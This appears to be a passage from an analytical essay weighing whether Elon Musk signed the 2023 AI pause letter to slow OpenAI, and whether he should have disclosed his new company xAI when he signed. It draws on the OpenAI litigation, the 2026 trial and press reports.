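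Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, objected that if humans are bound to lose control, it makes no difference who builds the technology first. But the first builder might shape an uncontrollable AI's goals, which is what Musk meant in 2023 by growing one "in a good way". Landymore also noted, however, that Musk, as reported, didn't argue that his company would build it more safely than the others. Without that argument, the only reason left is the wish to win. The Future of Life Institute, which drafted the pause letter, had already rejected such reasoning in its FAQ, writing that "nobody 'wins'" by developing systems that may be uncontrollable.

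On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling on the industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could catch up. Musk replied, "Dario is right." *OpenAI boss and Elon Musk back calls to put brakes on ‘reckless’* (Irish Times, 2026) and *'Dario is right'* (Bates, 2026) both reported this as support for a slowdown. His reply came about four weeks after he told the Cursor staff that SpaceX needed to get there first. The two statements are consistent if he prefers a joint slowdown and races only without one, so this episode supports his defence.

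Amodei had proposed a step that a lab could take alone, letting outside evaluators work inside it with the same access as employees. Grech (2026) recounts in *Dario Is Right* that Anthropic committed to this at once and that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. Musk's three words contained no commitment, which counts against him. President Trump attacked the idea two days later, and Grech wrote that as of 17 September neither Musk nor Altman had defended it. SpaceX could have admitted evaluators without falling behind anyone, so the argument that stopping alone is useless doesn't excuse Musk here.

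That spring, in his lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk had testified that he had "extreme concerns" about AI and had founded OpenAI as a nonprofit "for the public good". With the jury out of the room, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers observed that he was creating a company "in the exact same space" despite these risks, ABC7 News reported. She was discussing with lawyers how much of the trial to spend on AI's dangers, and she made no finding about his sincerity. Musk would presumably reply that he is in the field because of the risks. The judge described the conflict accurately, but her remark doesn't show which explanation is right.

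Musk's spending shows no sign of restraint. In December 2025, Lee expected that by the end of 2026 xAI's Colossus 2 data centre could complete more than 46 training runs the size of GPT-4's each month, or about one every 16 hours. A single run would have taken 10,000 A100s seven months.

By November 2026, SpaceX was making more than half its money by renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google, according to *'Sell compute because we can’t compete'* (Udinmwen, 2026), and Musk had warned that this might be more profitable than developing new AI. This business is hard to reconcile with the claim that he competes to keep the technology out of worse hands. He might defend renting to Anthropic, which he reportedly praised to the Cursor staff. Renting to Google is harder to defend, because he has said that he helped found OpenAI as a "counterweight to Google", and in 2023 he named Google DeepMind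 as one of the two powers that made a third option necessary.

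## Did Musk sign to slow a rival, and should he have disclosed his company?

Musk could have kept to the letter's terms and still signed it for a bad reason. Some critics say he wanted OpenAI to stop so that he could catch up. Others say he should have disclosed that he was founding a competitor. These accusations need separate answers, because a signatory's motives don't determine whether he is open about his interests.

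### The catch-up theory

The week before the GPU purchase became news, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman told CNBC that some of the people behind the letter wanted leaders such as OpenAI to "slow down" so that they themselves "can speed up". He described Musk's prominent part in it as a strategic move. Within a day of the Insider report, a commentary on the same site, *Elon Musk's AI ambitions for Twitter show that some of the people* (2023), offered Musk as "Exhibit A" for Hoffman's view and concluded that Musk's plea looked like "at least partially a business move".

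OpenAI (2025) made the same case in court on 9 April 2025, in counterclaims to a lawsuit Musk had filed in 2024 over its move from nonprofit to for-profit. It alleged that Musk "quietly created" xAI in March 2023 and days later "noisily supported" a moratorium on anything more advanced than GPT-4. The moratorium, it said, would have stalled OpenAI "while all others, most notably Musk, caught up". OpenAI also alleged that he spent the months before xAI's public launch recruiting researchers by promising to create a rival to OpenAI.

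These are a competitor's allegations. The order of events is right, since Nevada registered X.AI Corp. 13 days before the date on the letter. There is much less support for the claim about Musk's purpose. The counterclaims quote his emails from OpenAI's early years at length, but cite no private message of his about the moratorium. The only warning they attribute to him when discussing it, that such models posed "profound risks to society and humanity", comes from the letter, which the Future of Life Institute's staff wrote. OpenAI explicitly alleges only the effect the moratorium would have had, and leaves readers to infer the purpose from its wider account of a campaign to "clear the field for himself". Its list of what that campaign forced it to spend money on includes lawsuits, a demand for records and a $97.4 billion takeover bid that it calls a sham, but not the letter.

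### What a pause would have gained him

A cap at GPT-4's level favours companies below it. OpenAI would have had to stop training anything stronger, while Musk could have spent the six months catching up without breaking the letter's terms.

But Musk's gain from a pause would have been limited. If the leader pauses for six months, a follower catches up by at most six months, and xAI was much further behind than that. It didn't release a model trained with more compute than GPT-4 until August 2024, 17 months after GPT-4 came out. At the end of a six-month pause, it would still have been training Grok-1, which turned out weaker than GPT-4. Google, which already had experienced teams and plenty of hardware, would probably have gained more. Business Insider noted that Microsoft had built OpenAI a supercomputer with 10,000 GPUs in 2020, so Musk was buying about as many chips as OpenAI had used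 three years earlier, though his were presumably faster. However, Musk couldn't know in March 2023 how long xAI would take, and the letter called for a pause of "at least" six months.

Standing to gain from a pause is also poor evidence of motive, since it does not help much in predicting who supported one. Hoffman had co-founded Inflection AI, a young company that also trailed OpenAI, so a pause would have helped him, but he opposed it. He had ties on both sides, however, since he had also sat on OpenAI's board, as Sternlicht (2023) noted in *Reid Hoffman, the cofounder of LinkedIn, says not to ‘fumble the future’*. Aidan Gomez, the head of another start-up, Cohere, also opposed the proposal and called it "not plausibly implementable", Mollman reported, but the heads of Stability AI and Conjecture signed the letter.

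If Tegmark's statement that Musk had no part in drafting the letter is true, Musk also didn't choose the threshold, which was the term that suited him best. He could still have signed because he noticed that it suited him.

An open letter was a poor way to stop a rival, because OpenAI was free to ignore it. Musk said at an event in June 2023 that he had never expected anyone to agree to a pause. If that's true, he can't have been relying on one to let him catch up, but he said it after the letter had failed, when it was convenient to say. A letter that nobody obeys can still embarrass a company or encourage regulators to act against it, and Musk repeated his call for strong regulation at the same event. Signing the letter was unlikely to slow OpenAI, but it took him little effort.

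The signature is therefore very little evidence of Musk's motive, since he would have signed whether he feared AI or wanted to hold OpenAI back. He could have bought the GPUs with either motive too. Better evidence would be what he did before he had a company to protect, or what he said in private.

### Fear and control

Musk began warning about AI years before xAI existed. At the trial in 2026, he testified that he had talked about AI safety to "anyone and everyone" and that his brother had called it a "buzzkill", according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, challenged part of this account by asking whether anyone but Musk had ever claimed that Musk's meeting with President Obama was about AI safety.

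Axios reported that Savitt spent hours implying that Musk's fears sharpened whenever someone else was in charge. He didn't try to show that the fears were fake. His suggestion is more plausible than the simple catch-up theory, and Musk's time at OpenAI offers some support for it. According to OpenAI's counterclaims, when the founders discussed creating a for-profit company in 2017, Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control". His co-founder Ilya Sutskever replied that this risked an "AGI dictatorship", meaning one man's control over artificial general intelligence. OpenAI's lawyers chose which emails to quote, but the exchange is hard to read as anything but a fight over control.

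Josh Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, testified that Musk explained at a February 2018 staff meeting why he was leaving. Achiam recalled that Musk seemed to want to build AGI "very fast" because he feared what someone else would do with it. When Achiam objected that racing was unsafe, Musk called him a "jackass", according to KTVU's *Live updates* from the courthouse. Achiam has a stake in OpenAI worth more than $50 million, so he is hardly neutral. Still, Musk gave a similar motive for founding xAI in 2023, saying he wanted to grow an AI in a good way.

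Musk also didn't hold xAI to the standard he applied to OpenAI. Axios reported that he told the court AI could end up "killing us all" if profit-seekers were involved, then acknowledged that xAI was a for-profit company. In her closing argument, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy asked why he hadn't founded xAI as an open-source nonprofit if he believed AGI had to be built that way.

Musk probably had mixed motives when he signed. He thought powerful AI was dangerous, he thought it was more dangerous in OpenAI's hands than in his own, and OpenAI was ahead of him. All three gave him a reason to want OpenAI to slow down, and he may not have known how much each one mattered.

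Musk gave a simpler answer under oath. In a pretrial deposition in September 2025, he said he had signed the letter because "it seemed like a good idea". He denied a competitive motive and said, "I just wanted AI safety to be prioritised," according to Bizz Buzz's *Musk attacks OpenAI’s safety record in deposition, defends xAI’s Grok* (2026), which covered the transcript when it became public that February. The oath adds a little weight to his answer, because it is very difficult to prove someone wrong about his own reasons. Musk also conceded there that he had given OpenAI about $44.8 million, less than half of the $100 million he had previously claimed, so his descriptions of his own good works need checking.

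While discussing the letter, Musk contrasted Grok's safety record with that of ChatGPT, which he said had apparently led people to suicide. By 2025 he was using safety as an argument against a competitor's product, but that is weak evidence of what he was thinking in March 2023.

### What a signatory should disclose

On 30 April 2026 Savitt asked Musk why he hadn't disclosed xAI when he signed the letter. Musk answered that it was "just an open, non-binding letter" and that hundreds of other people had signed it, according to Adi Robertson's post in The Verge's live blog, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. xAI was incorporated before Musk signed, so he had a company to disclose, though the post reverses the order of the two events.

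Musk's answer was accurate but didn't address the question. The letter's non-binding status would matter if Savitt had accused him of breaking a promise. But a non-binding letter can only work by persuading people, and its persuasiveness depends partly on who signed it, so the signatories' interests matter more. Musk was one of many signatories, but Reuters and Fortune put his name in the headlines of their first reports.

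There is no general rule about what people who sign open letters should disclose. Scientific journals ask authors to declare competing interests so that readers can take them into account. It seems reasonable that a signatory should likewise disclose an interest if it would change how much weight a sensible reader gives his name and the reader couldn't easily find out about it. The heads of Stability AI and Conjecture met this standard just by giving their job titles. Musk's entry, "CEO of SpaceX, Tesla & Twitter", did not mention that he was also the sole director of a new AI company.

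In Musk's defence, his plans were already partly public. The press had reported on them in February, and reporters found the Nevada filing within about five weeks. Founders also often keep quiet about a company until they have something to show, and incorporation alone needn't mean much. In September 2017, according to OpenAI's counterclaims, Musk had Jared Birchall register a Delaware company called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc., for a for-profit version of OpenAI that he would control. His co-founders refused, and the plan came to nothing.

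If X.AI had been another shell like that, Musk could reasonably have left it off the list. But Twitter had probably hired two DeepMind researchers by then, and around that time he told Isaacson that he was starting an AI company. He had a real interest in how the pause turned out, and he should have disclosed it. "Concealment" is a little strong for this omission, since the company's registration was public, but readers of the letter had no reason to check it.

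The Future of Life Institute doesn't seem to have said publicly whether it knew about X.AI. Musk was one of its advisers and a past donor, so he could easily have told it. If he did, the institute shares the blame for leaving the company out of his entry in the list of signatories. Otherwise, he left an organisation he advised to defend the letter without knowing a fact that critics were bound to use against it.

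OpenAI alleges that Musk hid his company on another occasion, which would be more serious if true. It says that a few weeks after the letter, his lawyer demanded confidential documents from OpenAI "without ever disclosing he was building a competitor in secret". The demand was supposedly made out of a former donor's concern about Microsoft's influence. Anyone asking a company for confidential documents ought to mention that he is setting up a rival. But OpenAI's own dates make the secrecy doubtful. It says that Musk criticised it on national television two weeks after he got access, and it cites a CNBC interview from mid-May. That puts his access around the start of May, and newspapers had been reporting on his start-up since 14 April.

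### How the trial ended

Musk sued OpenAI and its leaders for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, a jury of nine took less than two hours to decide unanimously that he had filed both claims after the legal deadline (the statute of limitations), according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026). The verdict was advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims the same day. The verdict form shows that the jurors answered only the questions about the deadline, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026).

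One of OpenAI's defences did concern xAI. OpenAI argued that Musk had "unclean hands" because he had tried to hire away its employees for a rival business. Under that doctrine, a court can refuse to help a claimant who has himself acted wrongly in the same matter. The jury decided the case on the deadline, so it never reached this argument. Even if it had, it could have accepted the defence without forming any view of the letter, because the alleged wrong was the recruiting. The judge had also repeatedly stopped both sides from presenting evidence on AI safety, Law360 reported, so the trial was a poor test of how sincere Musk's worries were.

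After the verdict, both sides claimed things the jury had not found. Savitt told reporters that the verdict confirmed the lawsuit was a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", according to the Daily Journal. He was talking about the lawsuit, not the letter. Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality", which is fair if grudging, but he also said that OpenAI's leaders had undoubtedly enriched themselves by "stealing a charity".

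Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult to win, Fortune (2026) reported, and there appears to be no ruling on one so far. In August 2025 Gonzalez Rogers had refused Musk's request to dismiss OpenAI's counterclaims, BNN Bloomberg (2025) reported. That decision meant that OpenAI had stated a valid legal claim, but it did not settle whether the allegations were true. The May verdict concerned Musk's claims, and there appears to be no reported decision on the merits of OpenAI's. No court seems to have decided yet why Musk signed the letter or whether he should have mentioned xAI.

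### Musk's motive and the letter's argument

Even if Musk signed only to hold OpenAI back, that wouldn't refute the letter. The letter argued that labs were racing to build systems nobody could reliably control, that competition kept any one of them from slowing down, and that they should therefore stop together. Readers can check each of these claims without trusting Musk, and his motives for signing don't make them less likely to be true.

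Musk's motive matters to anyone who believed the letter because of who had signed it. Most people can't judge for themselves how dangerous a large language model is, so they reasonably rely on people who know more. Someone who would profit from being believed is a less reliable witness. Musk's signature carried some weight because he had helped to found OpenAI and knew how such a lab worked. Readers who knew about X.AI could have given his signature less weight, so his failure to disclose the company matters even if his motives were good.

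But the letter hardly depended on Musk. It had over 33,000 signatories by September 2023, according to Fortune (2023), and Bengio and Russell were much better placed than he was to judge the technology. The letter's opponents had commercial interests too. Business Insider reported that Bill Gates and Meta's Andrew Bosworth called a pause unrealistic. Gates had co-founded Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, and Meta was building its own AI models. Those interests are a reason to give their opinions less weight, as with Musk's, but their objection that a pause was unworkable could still be right.

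Musk's conduct is relevant to that objection, whatever his motives were. The pause was supposed to include every key actor, but one of the drafters' best-known supporters had just started an AI company that wasn't on the list. Existing labs would have had good reason to worry that newcomers like this could spend the six months catching up, and some might be much harder to find than a company registered under Musk's name. This fits the drafters' description of a race that nobody could safely leave. It also makes their proposed pause, which the labs were supposed to arrange quickly among themselves, look harder to achieve than they admitted.
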